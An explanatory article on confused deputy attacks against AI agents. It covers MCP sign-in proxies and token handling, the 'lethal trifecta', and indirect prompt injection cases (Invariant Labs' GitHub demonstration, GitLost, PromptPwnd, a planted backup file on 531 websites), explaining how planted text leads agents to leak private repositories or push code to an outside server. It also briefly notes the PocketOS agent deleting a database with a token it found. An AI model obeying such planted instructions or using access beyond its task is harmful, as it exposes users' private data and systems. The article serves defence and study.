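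The UT Austin lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* show how this works on a modern operating system. A launcher program with few permissions opens the output file and passes the open file to the compiler. If the launcher can't open BILL, the attempt fails.

Hardy reports that systems built this way were usually smaller than conventional ones and performed very well. Hardy's employer had developed such a system, so this isn't a neutral assessment, but the argument about the billing file doesn't depend on these claims about size and performance.

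Capabilities prevent only some confused deputy attacks. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove that they stop attacks in which the attacker tells the deputy where to write, as in Hardy's case. Capabilities don't stop attacks in which the deputy already holds the right capability and the attacker influences what it writes, or which of two actions it takes. One of their examples could represent a web server that copies a visitor's text into a protected database. The visitor never names the database but can still damage it through the server. Capabilities alone prevent all confused deputy attacks only under restrictions that, as the researchers admit, make their programming language useless for almost all practical purposes.

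The paper's alternative is provenance tracking, which labels each value with the parties that influenced it. The system refuses to write a value anywhere that one of those parties couldn't have written. In the paper's small language, this stops every confused deputy attack if the labels also cover influence over which branch of the program runs, but tracking that influence slows the program down.

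An agent on GitHub is more like the web server than the compiler. It often has good reason to write to the repository, and the danger is that a stranger's text affects what it writes.

### The browser's older version

Web browsers have had a confused deputy problem for decades, called cross-site request forgery. Suppose a user logs in to a discussion forum and then opens an unrelated website in another tab. That site can make the browser submit a form to the forum. The browser attaches the forum's cookie, as it traditionally does with every request to the forum, and the forum carries out the request as if the user had made it. The unrelated site is U and the browser is D, because only the browser can post in the user's name.

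The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this. It keeps the unrelated site from reading the forum's reply, but by then the forum has already carried out the request. Browsers ask a server for permission before sending some requests, but ordinary form submissions are older than this check, and browsers still send them without it.

The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft cookie standard, *Cookies* (2026), traces the problem to ambient authority. The web address identifies what to act on and the cookie provides the permission, so an attacker can choose the address and the browser will add the cookie. The draft suggests that developers consider putting a secret in the address itself, making the address a kind of capability, but cautions that this is not a complete solution.

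Most defences leave the cookie in place and check where the request started. A site can include in its own forms an unpredictable value that other sites can't read, and reject any submission without it. It can also mark a cookie as SameSite, which tells the browser to withhold it from some or all requests that begin on other sites. Under the strictest setting, a user who follows a link from an email to a private page may get an error, so the IETF draft suggests using two cookies, one for reading and a stricter one for writing.

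These defences don't help when an agent reads planted text on GitHub and then clicks a button on GitHub. The click comes from GitHub's own page, so the form contains the right value and the browser attaches even the strictest cookie. (Sign-in through OAuth has its own form of the confused deputy, in which one party benefits from a consent that the user gave to another.)

### Stolen credentials, software flaws and harmful users

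*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists credential theft separately from the confused deputy problem. In credential theft, an attacker takes a token from an agent or tool and uses it from somewhere else. One defence is to tie the token to a secret key that only its rightful holder has. This doesn't stop a confused deputy, because the rightful holder makes the request. The PocketOS agent, which deleted a database with a token it had found, wasn't a confused deputy either, because nobody without authority had asked it to delete anything.

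A software bug can also give people more power than they should have, but it needs a different repair from a confused deputy. If a bug let an account with read-only access push code, GitHub could fix the faulty permission check. In Hardy's case, however, the operating system applied its rules correctly. Rajani and colleagues call the confused deputy a "privilege escalation attack", which is confusing because many people associate that phrase with bugs.

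In the remaining case, the user asks for something harmful. If a maintainer spitefully tells an agent to delete the project, the first condition fails because the maintainer already has the right to delete it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of misuse by a logged-in user. In jailbreaking, the user tries to get a model to do something its safety training forbids. In direct prompt injection, the user tells an agent to disregard its developer's instructions, as when a customer asks a service agent to reveal a confidential pricing method. The service agent is arguably a confused deputy too, since it has access to the method and the customer has no right to see it.

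### Testing the definition on a GitHub agent

Suppose the maintainer of a public project asks an agent to sort the new issues. The agent uses the maintainer's access token. A stranger has planted instructions in one issue, and the agent follows them and changes a workflow file. GitHub corresponds to Hardy's operating system, which checks permissions and carries out requests, and the agent corresponds to D. Whether the agent is a confused deputy depends on who counts as U.

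| Condition | Maintainer as U | Issue author as U |
|---|---|---|
| U lacks the privilege | No, the maintainer may edit workflow files | Yes |
| D has the privilege | Yes, through the maintainer's token | Yes, through the maintainer's token |
| U sends D a request | Yes, to sort the issues | Only if planted text counts as a request |
| The request causes D to use the privilege | Only indirectly, by sending the agent to the issue | Yes |

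The definition's first condition fails if U is the maintainer, but if U is the issue author, only the third condition is in doubt. Hardy's user ran the compiler and typed a file name into it, whereas the issue author posted text on a website and may not know which agent will read it. But the issue author wrote the text so that an agent would act on it, and the agent did. It would be odd if an attacker could escape the definition by leaving a request where the deputy will find it instead of delivering it directly.

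*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proposes a rule that doesn't depend on who made a request. An action may go ahead only if every principal whose information influenced it has permission for that action. For example, if Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from a report that Ben wrote, both Ava and Ben need permission to make the update. The rule also applies to the issue author, even one who is an honest stranger reporting a typo. Because the stranger doesn't have permission to push changes, the agent couldn't push the correction even if the maintainer wanted it to. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt acknowledge that their system can block legitimate tasks, and they make no claim about how useful an agent would be under it.

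Siu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for an agent that uses its own higher permissions on behalf of a logged-in user who lacks them. For example, an employee might ask a company's agent for everyone's salary, and the agent might look up the salaries because it has access to the personnel database. They would classify the GitHub case as indirect prompt injection, which requires that the instructions came from an unauthenticated source and that the action doesn't serve the user's task. The second requirement sensibly excludes the typo correction if the maintainer asked the agent to fix reported mistakes, because the correction then serves the task. Similarly, an agent cooking from a website's recipe should follow the instruction to bake at 350°F.

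The distinction matters because the two situations need different remedies. The company can prevent the salary leak by making the agent act with the employee's permissions. The GitHub agent already acts with its user's permissions, which is what makes the stranger's text dangerous. *Silent Egress* (2026) distinguishes traditional cases, where it is unclear which party the deputy serves, from agent cases, where it is unclear what that party intended. *Delegation Without Trust* uses "confused deputy" for cases like the one on GitHub, in which injected content manipulates an agent that holds legitimate authority. Using the term for both situations seems reasonable, since in both someone benefits from authority they don't have, but a developer who applies the remedy from the salary case to the GitHub agent will leave it exposed.

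### How agents differ from the compiler

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, name three differences from the operating-system case.

Hardy's compiler would have overwritten BILL every time, so Tymshare could reproduce the fault and test a repair. An agent's decisions depend on the text it reads and are partly random, so it might ignore a planted instruction in ten tests and follow it in the eleventh.

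An agent's authority also passes through more parties than the compiler's did. At Tymshare, one operating system tracked who had started the compiler and which licence it had. An agent's authority may pass from a user to the company that runs the agent, then to a main agent and several helper agents, before reaching a service that can identify only the last of them.

Finally, the attacker's request arrives as content, such as a sentence in a document or email, instead of as an explicit command, so the attacker doesn't need an account on the system or access to the agent.

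Surapani and colleagues combine all three in an example. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which only requires reading. One message contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but not the restriction to reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can identify the caller, but it can't tell that the request came from an email.

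### The argument that agents are confused deputies

Anyone whose text the agent reads has some chance of using the agent's authority if the model can't reliably separate instructions from data, the agent holds standing authority, and the service checks only the credential.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can train a model to give priority to real instructions, or mark which text is data, but these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. A model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far, as an NCSC expert explains in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

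This shows how models work, but not how often they fail. People also lack a built-in boundary between instructions and data, yet most can read a threatening letter without obeying it. Surapani and colleagues, who favour checks outside the model, accept that training makes models propose unauthorised actions less often. But models still propose them sometimes, and an attacker can keep trying.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt have a stronger reply, which would apply even to a model that read perfectly. An agent could see exactly the same words in two runs, written in one by a colleague with the necessary permission and in the other by an outsider. A safeguard that relies only on what the model sees must treat both runs the same, so it either lets the outsider through or blocks the colleague. Developers could add a label naming the author, but the safeguard would then rely on the system's records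 of who wrote what, as the two researchers recommend.

The proof also suggests that the premise is not quite right. An agent that never followed instructions found in data would be safe, but it couldn't follow a recipe or fix a bug from a report. The agent needs to know whose instructions may lead to which actions, and it often can't tell from the text alone.

Developers habitually give agents standing authority, but they could instead issue a narrow permission for each task and withdraw it afterwards. Surapani and colleagues argue that the confused deputy problem can't arise if a program can use only the capabilities it has been handed. However, they found no agent framework that enforces this from end to end. It's also hard to know in advance which permissions an instruction like "triage these tickets" will require. And the result from Rajani and colleagues still applies: an agent whose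 only capability is to write to one repository can still write what a stranger wants there. Narrow permissions are worth using because they reduce the damage, but an agent can still be confused into misusing whatever authority it still has.

Besides the credential, GitHub checks the account's permissions and the form of the arguments. But an action prompted by a stranger passes these checks as easily as one the maintainer wanted. According to Surapani and colleagues, a check close to the model can use the most information about the task but is the easiest to bypass, while a check at the service is hard to bypass but can often use only the identity of the credential's holder. If the software between the model and the service does the checking, the service may not need more information.

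### What three agent frameworks check by default

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether that software does. It covers LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are toolkits for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic read specific versions of their public code to see whether, before a tool call from the model takes effect, anything checks that its particular argument values are allowed and refuses the call if in doubt.

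None of the three did this by default. All of them limit the tools available to the model, a control Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool the model named and run it with the arguments the model supplied. They may check that an account number has the right form, but not that it belongs to the right person. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and relies on keys with restricted permissions, but within those limits it forwards whatever customer and amount the model chose.

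"Capability" here means almost the opposite of what it meant to Hardy, whose capabilities each covered one particular file. A capability gate gives the model access to a whole tool, such as "issue a refund", and lets it name the recipient. The name is therefore separate from the permission again, as it was at Tymshare.

Mellafe Zuvic built a test with an imitation payment system and a fixed tool call standing in for the output of a manipulated model. The call changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal code carried it out, and a companion test with LlamaIndex gave the same result. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the LangChain call through ScopeGate, a checking program written for the study. It applies rules that a human operator sets in advance and the model can't change. ScopeGate allows a call only if the tool is on a list, restricted arguments have approved values,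 any amount of money is within a limit, and the call has an idempotency key where it needs one. It blocked this call because the attacker's account wasn't an approved value.

ScopeGate also blocked all 48 prepared unauthorised calls. An earlier version had let one through because the amount was "not a number", a special value that computers use for invalid results, and the comparison with the limit didn't catch it. In another test, a model attacked ScopeGate for 40 rounds and learned the reason for each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed. ScopeGate allowed all 10 legitimate calls. These are small tests that the program's own author designed, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't present them as proof that nobody can get past ScopeGate.

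A separate comparison of 27 models is relevant to the objection that better training will solve the problem. When planted text presented a forbidden action as part of the task, 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a flagship, never attempted it, while GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model, always did. The comparison counted attempts in a sealed test environment, not successful attacks. The results suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal, although some flagships also attempted the action often.

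The frameworks leave it to developers to add the missing check or require a human's approval. The finding concerns what happens if developers do neither. The missing check isn't a bug in the usual sense, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't report it as one.

ScopeGate's method suits payments because an operator can list the approved accounts. An operator could likewise list the repositories the GitHub agent may write to and the labels it may add, but nobody can list every acceptable comment or code change in advance. A stranger's text could therefore influence the content of a pull request in an approved repository without violating the operator's list.

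## Confused deputies in sign-in and token handling

In the security guidance for MCP, the "confused deputy" is an ordinary server between AI applications and a service such as GitHub. An attacker exploits consent that the user gave to someone else. The attack never goes through a language model, so a model that ignored every planted instruction would not prevent it.

### One identity for every application

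Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls such a server an MCP proxy server. Suppose a company runs a proxy called IssueDesk, which lets any AI application work with GitHub issues. IssueDesk grants the applications access and issues their tokens, but GitHub treats IssueDesk as a single program with one fixed client ID (the identifier a program uses during sign-in), whichever application the user has open.

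Developers use this arrangement because older services don't support the way MCP registers AI applications. An AI application may connect to servers its developers have never heard of, so MCP lets it register itself automatically and receive a client ID immediately. This is called dynamic client registration. GitHub and Google don't support it, according to Alpic's *The July 2026 MCP release changes how AI assistants sign users*, so developers put a server that does in front of them. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that most MCP servers are proxies of this kind. The company's researchers found that flaws in several well-known organisations' servers let an attacker take over an account after one click.

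The guidance lists four conditions, and the attack needs all of them:

1. The proxy uses one fixed client ID with GitHub.
2. The proxy lets new AI applications register themselves.
3. GitHub leaves a cookie in the user's browser after the first consent and doesn't ask again for the same client ID.
4. The proxy doesn't ask for separate consent for each application before sending the user to GitHub.

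The user first connects a legitimate application through IssueDesk and approves access on GitHub's consent page. Later, an attacker registers another application with IssueDesk, gives a return address they control, and gets the user to open a sign-in link. GitHub receives IssueDesk's client ID and the cookie, so it skips the consent page. IssueDesk then issues a code for the attacker's application, and the user's browser delivers it to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and can use the user's GitHub account through IssueDesk.

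GitHub correctly records that the user agreed to IssueDesk. The mistake is to treat that agreement as covering every application behind IssueDesk. This fits the general definition of a confused deputy, because the attacker lacks access to the account but sends a request that leads the proxy, which has access, to use it.

The attack needs all four conditions. If every application had its own client ID at GitHub, the cookie for the legitimate one wouldn't cover the attacker's. If strangers couldn't register applications, the attacker would have no application to receive the code. If GitHub asked the user every time, the user would see an unexpected question and could refuse. This is probably the weakest of the four safeguards, since GitHub's page would name IssueDesk, which the user already trusts. If IssueDesk itself asked the user about each application, the user would see an unfamiliar name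 before the browser reached GitHub.

### What a proxy has to do

IssueDesk can't change how GitHub remembers consent, and it usually can't give each application its own identity there. The required protections therefore concentrate on the missing separate consent:

| Required protection | Effect on the conditions |
|---|---|
| Record which applications each user has approved, and check the record before sending the user to GitHub | Removes the lack of separate consent |
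| Show a consent page with the application's name, the GitHub permissions it wants and its return address | Lets the user recognise an unfamiliar application, so that the separate consent means something |
| Prevent other websites from submitting the consent form or embedding the page | Keeps an attacker from faking the separate consent |
| Tie any consent cookie to one application | Keeps the proxy's own cookie from recreating the problem of remembered consent |
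| Accept only the exact return address that the application registered | Sends the code only where the user agreed to send it |
| Create a random, single-use value after the user approves, and check it when the browser returns from GitHub | Keeps an attacker from going around the separate consent |

If the proxy sets the random value before the user approves, an attacker can bypass the consent page.

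A consent page is also not enough if the proxy doesn't check the user's answer. OSV's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes this failure in FastMCP, a popular framework for building MCP servers. When GitHub sent a code back, FastMCP's proxy didn't properly verify that the user had consented. GitHub skips its own consent page for programs the user has already authorised, so neither GitHub nor the proxy reliably confirmed consent. Version 3.2.0 fixed the flaw, which affected all earlier versions.

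GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) describes an earlier, similar confused deputy flaw in FastMCP that allowed account takeover when servers relied on sign-in services such as Microsoft's Entra ID, which also lacks dynamic registration. The maintainers of a major framework got this wrong twice, so developers who write their own proxies probably will too. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP server* may help them, as it includes a sample consent page that names the application and shows where access will go.

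*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 119 live servers that used OAuth, 81 of which relayed users to another service. It found that 114 of the 119 let an anonymous party register any return address, and 72 did not show the return address on the consent page. Every server had at least one flaw, and the researchers confirmed 325 flaws in total.

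The researchers selected only servers that offered dynamic registration, and almost none of these restricted it properly. We can infer little from that result about servers without dynamic registration. The researchers also had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls. They stopped before accessing any real user's data, so the count covers weaknesses, not successful takeovers.

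### Tokens that work in the wrong place

If a token for one service also works at another, an attacker can misuse it without tricking a proxy. Suppose a company has two MCP servers, Calendar and Payroll, and one authorization server issues tokens for both. An employee connects an AI assistant to Calendar only. If Payroll checks only that a token is genuine and hasn't expired, it will accept the employee's Calendar token. Someone who finds that token in Calendar's logs could look up the employee's salary.

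The remedy is audience binding, which ties a token to its intended recipient:

1. The assistant names Calendar's address in a `resource` parameter, both when it requests authorization and when it collects the token.
2. The authorization server records that address in the token as its audience.
3. Payroll reads the audience, sees that the token is for Calendar, and rejects it.

Model Context Protocol requires the application to send the `resource` parameter and the MCP server to check that the token was issued for it. In between, the authorization server has to issue the token for the requested server, which works only if it supports the parameter, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*. FastMCP's proxy didn't properly handle the parameter and issued tokens for a general address set at start-up, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-69196* (2026). Tokens could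 therefore be reused across MCP servers until version 2.14.2 fixed the flaw.

Now suppose Calendar needs the employee's leave dates from Payroll. The easy solution is for the assistant to give Calendar a Payroll token, which Calendar forwards unchanged. This is token passthrough, and the specification forbids it. Model Context Protocol gives several reasons:

- Calendar may be unable to read the token, so it can't tell which application is calling.
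- Payroll's logs may attribute the request to someone other than Calendar, which makes an incident harder to investigate.
- Payroll may assume that Calendar has already checked the token, when Calendar has only passed it along.
- A thief with a stolen Payroll token can use Calendar as a relay for extracting data.

The guidance also describes passthrough as a possible confused deputy problem, since Payroll may trust the token as if it came from Calendar itself.

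Calendar should instead refuse any token that isn't for Calendar, and get a separate token from Payroll's authorization server for its own requests to Payroll. This takes more work, but the guidance recommends it even for a server that only relays requests, because that server may need its own security controls later, and they are easier to add if the tokens were separate from the start.

Audience binding limits where a token works but doesn't restrict who can use it, so someone who steals a Calendar token can still use it to access Calendar.

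### What the July 2026 revision changed

The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) already included the ban on token passthrough and the recipient check. Several of the authorization changes in the July 2026 revision address problems that arise when one application uses many authorization servers. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) argues that the authorization changes add no fundamentally new concepts and instead apply established OAuth practice to MCP. This seems right, and it is an advantage because security engineers have years of experience with these methods.

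**Checking who issued a response.** An assistant might connect to twenty MCP servers with different authorization servers, one of them run by an attacker. In a mix-up attack, the attacker tries to get the assistant to send the hostile server a code that an honest server issued. Lauber (2026) proposed the countermeasure that MCP adopted. Before opening the user's browser, the assistant records the identity of the authorization server it expects to respond. The response should include the issuer's identity in a field called `iss`, and the assistant must check that the two identities match exactly before it sends the code anywhere. If they differ, it must not act on the response or even display an error message from it.

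The check has a gap because the application skips it when a response lacks `iss` and the server hasn't announced that it sends the field. If the server has announced this, the application must reject a response without `iss`. Model Context Protocol only recommends that servers send the field, so that older ones keep working, but a later revision is expected to require it.

Some applications store credentials that identify them to an authorization server. The new revision requires an application to record which server issued them and never to use them with another server. If an MCP server switches to a different authorization server, an application that registered itself dynamically has to register again. An application whose credentials were arranged in advance should show an error instead of trying the old ones.

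**Publishing a client ID instead of requesting one.** The revision also deprecates dynamic registration in favour of client ID metadata documents, which Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes. The application's developer publishes a small file at a secure web address, and that address becomes the application's client ID. The file contains the same address, the application's name and its permitted return addresses. During sign-in, the authorization server fetches the file, checks that it contains the address it was fetched from, and refuses any return address not listed in it. The server then shows the user a consent page with the application's name.

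An attacker can't easily add a return address to another company's file, since that would require control of the company's website. However, anyone can publish a file of their own, so the method shows which web address an application belongs to, but not that its owner is honest. A proxy still needs its own consent page. The files also can't stop one program on the user's computer from impersonating another that receives its codes at the local address `localhost`. Authorization servers must therefore display the host name of the return address, and should add a warning if the address is only local.

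Metadata documents were already the preferred choice for unfamiliar applications in November 2025, and dynamic registration was formally deprecated in July. It still works, and Model Context Protocol's new policy requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. The latest version of the protocol's *Security Best Practices* notes that the confused deputy attack still applies to proxies that support dynamic registration.

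### A state handle is not proof of identity

In the guidance, a state handle is the identifier that a server now issues in place of a session, for example for a shopping basket. If the server lets anyone with the handle use the basket, an attacker who obtains or guesses the handle can change another user's order.

Model Context Protocol therefore forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. A server should generate handles at random, store each one with the user's identity, and reject it if anyone else presents it. The identity has to come from the verified access token, because a caller could put any name in the arguments. The protocol's release announcement lists the model's ability to see the handle and pass it between tools as a benefit. That visibility also means the handle can end up in saved conversations and other tools' logs, which is a good reason not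 to use it as a password.

### The NSA's criticism

The NSA criticised MCP's handling of tokens in May 2026, when the November revision was current. Authorization was optional, and the core specification didn't require tokens to be expired, renewed, revoked or protected against reuse. The agency warned that attackers could replay messages or take over valid sessions.

Authorization is still optional. That can make sense, because a public weather server may not need to identify its callers, and a server on the user's own machine can get its credentials locally. But the NSA gives the example of a weather server that someone later repurposes to handle sensitive data without adding the restrictions it now needs. Zhou and colleagues found that 3,233 of 7,973 live servers, about 41%, offered their tools without any authentication. Most of those they sampled appeared to be tests or demonstrations,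 but one was a company's internal system that exposed more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

The NSA somewhat overstated its case on token lifecycles. The November revision already required authorization servers to rotate refresh tokens for public clients. An application exchanges a refresh token for new access tokens, and rotation replaces the refresh token after use. A public client is an application that can't keep a secret, such as a program on the user's own computer. The July revision keeps this rule and adds advice on how applications should request and protect refresh tokens. Short lifetimes for access tokens remain only a recommendation, and Model Context Protocol's security requirements set no maximum lifetime and no rule about when to revoke a token.

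The July release does more to prevent reuse. It removes protocol sessions, so an attacker has no MCP session identifier to steal, and its issuer check makes it harder to divert an authorization code to the wrong server. But replay is still possible. The NSA recommended signing messages and giving them expiry times, but Model Context Protocol's list of changes includes neither. A stolen access token therefore works at its intended server until it expires or someone revokes it, and how long that takes still depends on the issuing service.

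## Writes triggered by instructions hidden in content the agent reads

An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection without stealing a token, by putting instructions where the agent will read them. On GitHub, that can be as easy as opening an issue. How much the attacker gains depends on what else the agent can read and where it can write.

### The lethal trifecta

The phrase "lethal trifecta" comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Simon Willison, a software developer who also coined the term "prompt injection", uses it for an agent that combines three things:

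- access to private data, such as the code in a private repository
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data to the attacker

This kind of theft is possible only if the agent reads text from strangers, such as issues, has access to private files, and can send data out. Without access to private files, it has nothing to leak. If it reads only what its user wrote, it never reads the attacker's instructions. If it can't send anything out, it may still follow the instructions, but the attacker receives nothing.

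Willison counts any tool that can make an HTTP request as a way to leak data, including one that loads an image or gives the user a link to click. Even a search query containing a confidential paragraph would leak it, without any remote write. But a remote write is convenient for a thief, because the service stores the data and shows it to everyone who can read the page. A comment on a public issue or a pull request in a public repository is enough, since anyone can read them. People listing an agent's dangerous tools would probably think of email and file uploads long before they thought of comments.

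Willison lists fourteen AI products and features in which researchers found this weakness between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. They can't do this when users combine the tools themselves, and Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging users to mix tools from different sources. One tool might read email, another open private documents and a third post to the web, with no single company responsible for the result.

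On GitHub, a leak of this kind passes every permission check:

1. A maintainer asks an agent to look at the open issues in a public repository.
2. The agent reads a stranger's issue. GitHub allows this because anyone may read it.
3. The agent follows instructions in the issue and reads a file in a private repository. GitHub allows this because the maintainer may read it.
4. The agent puts the contents in a public comment. GitHub allows this because the maintainer may comment there.

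The stranger could have posted a comment without help, since GitHub lets most users comment on most public issues, but did not have permission to read the private file. Under the formal definition of a confused deputy, the misused privilege is (read, private file), and the write only delivers what the agent read.

This is a problem for any safeguard that looks only at writes. Rajani and colleagues, for example, proposed testing whether the attacker could have written to the same place directly. Here the attacker could have, so the comment passes. A safeguard has to either stop the agent at step 3 or track where the text came from until step 4.

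### Writes that damage need less

Planted instructions can also lead an agent to break things, even if it has no access to private data. The agent only needs to read untrusted content and have permission to change something valuable. An agent confined to one public repository has no secrets to leak, but instructions in a stranger's issue could still lead it to close other people's bug reports, delete a branch or alter a workflow file.

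| | A write that leaks | A write that damages |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent has to read | The attacker's text and some private data | The attacker's text |
| What the write has to do | Put the data where the attacker can see it | Change something that other people rely on |
| Is permission to comment enough? | Yes, if the issue is public | Rarely |
| Does undoing the write repair the harm? | No, because the attacker may already have a copy | Often, if someone notices in time and has the old version |

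The distinction matters when a developer decides which permissions to remove from an agent. Removing its access to private repositories prevents it from leaking their contents, but it can still delete a branch. Restricting it to comments prevents most of the damage, but it can still leak private data in a comment. Commenting would ordinarily rank as the mildest write on GitHub, but it can be among the most harmful when an agent follows hidden instructions.

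*GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) describes PromptPwnd, a type of prompt injection that Aikido Security disclosed in December 2025. It affected automated jobs on GitHub and GitLab that used agents such as Gemini CLI or Claude Code. Untrusted text could lead the agent to leak secrets or let an attacker take over the job. According to Aikido, the flaw affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, though a company could have a vulnerable job without having lost anything through it.

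Reports in this area often blur the difference between demonstrations, exposures and confirmed harm. In a demonstration, researchers attack accounts or repositories that they set up for the purpose. In an exposure, real users are open to attack, or real websites carry the planted text, but nobody has shown that anyone lost anything. Confirmed harm means that an attacker obtained or changed something that belonged to somebody else.

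### Invariant Labs' demonstration on GitHub

The best-known early case is a demonstration from May 2025, described in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner connected Anthropic's Claude Desktop to GitHub's own MCP server, using a test account with one public repository, which contained a Pac-Man game, and several private ones. They planted an issue in the public repository and then asked the agent to look at the open issues.

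The agent could access the account's private repositories as well as the public one. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but the researchers point out that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching.

The agent opened a pull request in the game's repository, where anyone on the internet could read it. The pull request contained the names of private repositories, the test user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

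Every tool in this case was genuine and worked as its developers intended. Invariant Labs concluded that the server's code wasn't at fault and that GitHub couldn't fix the problem alone by patching the server. It recommended continuous monitoring and limiting an agent to one repository per session. It sells tools for both, but its diagnosis doesn't depend on that commercial interest. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a comment on the demonstration, Willison agreed with the diagnosis. Willison had worried about people connecting several MCP servers that together made up the trifecta, but GitHub's server supplied all three parts on its own. Willison admitted not knowing the best fix.

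DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes a fix proposed on the server's own issue list, an optional filter that would show the agent only contributions from people who can already push to the repository. Those people could change the code anyway, so they would have less to gain from tricking an agent. DevClass calls the idea "interesting but crude", which seems fair, because public projects accept issues from strangers who find bugs, and an agent using this filter would miss most of those reports.

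The demonstration used Claude 4 Opus, then very new. Its safety training didn't prevent the leak, and Invariant Labs says many off-the-shelf prompt injection detectors also missed the attack. Much better models have since replaced it, so the case is now more useful for showing how the attack works than as evidence about current agents.

### GitLost

Fourteen months later, researchers at Noma Security caused a similar leak in GitHub's own agent product. GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a team describe an automated job in ordinary language for an agent running on Claude or GitHub Copilot to carry out. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text and replied with a comment.

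The workflow also had permission to read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Answering an issue in a public project does not obviously require that access.

The researchers opened a public issue that looked like a routine business request. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README (a project's introductory file) from a public and a private repository and posted both in a comment on the issue. GitHub's guardrails against such leaks failed in the test.

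Levi writes that an attacker needed no access or credentials. Opening an issue does require a GitHub account, but anyone can create one, and the attacker needs no connection to the organisation. The agent starts by itself when the event occurs, so, unlike in the Invariant case, the attacker doesn't have to wait for a maintainer to ask the agent for something. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that no human approves the agent's actions beforehand.

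Noma proposed adding a note to GitHub's documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. According to The Next Web's *GitLost*, GitHub knew that Noma planned to publish, but it hadn't added the note and didn't respond to questions from the technology news site The Register.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* summarises GitHub's existing guidance as giving workflows as few permissions as possible, limiting the agent's direct access to secrets, and sending privileged writes through separate jobs. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a post from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes a further control that labels content partly by how far the project trusts its author.

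SecurityWeek calls GitLost a security defect, which suggests that GitHub should fix it. Expert Insights blames a workflow with too many permissions, combined with a guardrail that failed, and this explains more. If the agent had been able to read only the public repository, it would have had nothing private to post, even if it had obeyed the planted text completely. But GitHub still shares responsibility with its customers, because it chose to add the guardrail and people will rely on it. Restricting the agent's writes would have helped much less, because the leak used the one write that the workflow was designed to make.

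GitLost is a demonstration, and Cross reported in September 2026 that nobody had found attackers using it. This is mildly reassuring, but an organisation could easily overlook one odd comment from its own agent.

### Azure DevOps

The problem also affects Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and planning work on it, because coding agents read text there as they do on GitHub. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports that instructions hidden in that text can lead an agent to access sensitive data using the developer's permissions.

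That supplies two parts of the trifecta, untrusted content and private data. The data gets out only if the agent then sends it somewhere or writes it where the attacker can look. Underhill describes what such instructions can do but doesn't report a theft from a particular company, so the case counts as an exposure rather than confirmed harm.

### Instructions on 531 websites

In the GitHub cases, the researchers wrote the planted text themselves, but Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found text that somebody else had planted. It published the finding on 5 December 2026, two days after observing the files. Abbi Labs' *531 websites served AI coding agents a "backup" file* and Antipov summarise it.

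All 531 domains served an identical file at an address where agents often look for a plain-text version of a web page. The file is written as advice on keeping backups, and an agent that followed it would send the project's history to an outside server called GitCopies. Unit 42 distinguishes this from earlier cases because the text is visible and doesn't give the model a new role to play. The file also includes some sensible precautions, so it reads like ordinary guidance for programmers.

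The agent would need permission to run commands on the developer's computer and reach the internet. Unlike in the other cases, it wouldn't need a GitHub token, because the outside server accepts uploads from anyone. Even if the developer restricted the agent's GitHub access to a single repository or removed it, the agent could still upload the copy on the laptop. GitHub would have no record of the upload, since the request never reaches GitHub.

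The write would push every branch and tag, which amounts to everything the developer has ever committed. Antipov points out that this includes a password that someone committed by mistake and later deleted, because Git keeps the old versions. Uncommitted changes would stay on the machine.

Whoever runs the server could read all of it. Other people might be able to as well, because the file describes access to the backup service's stored repositories as open, according to Abbi Labs.

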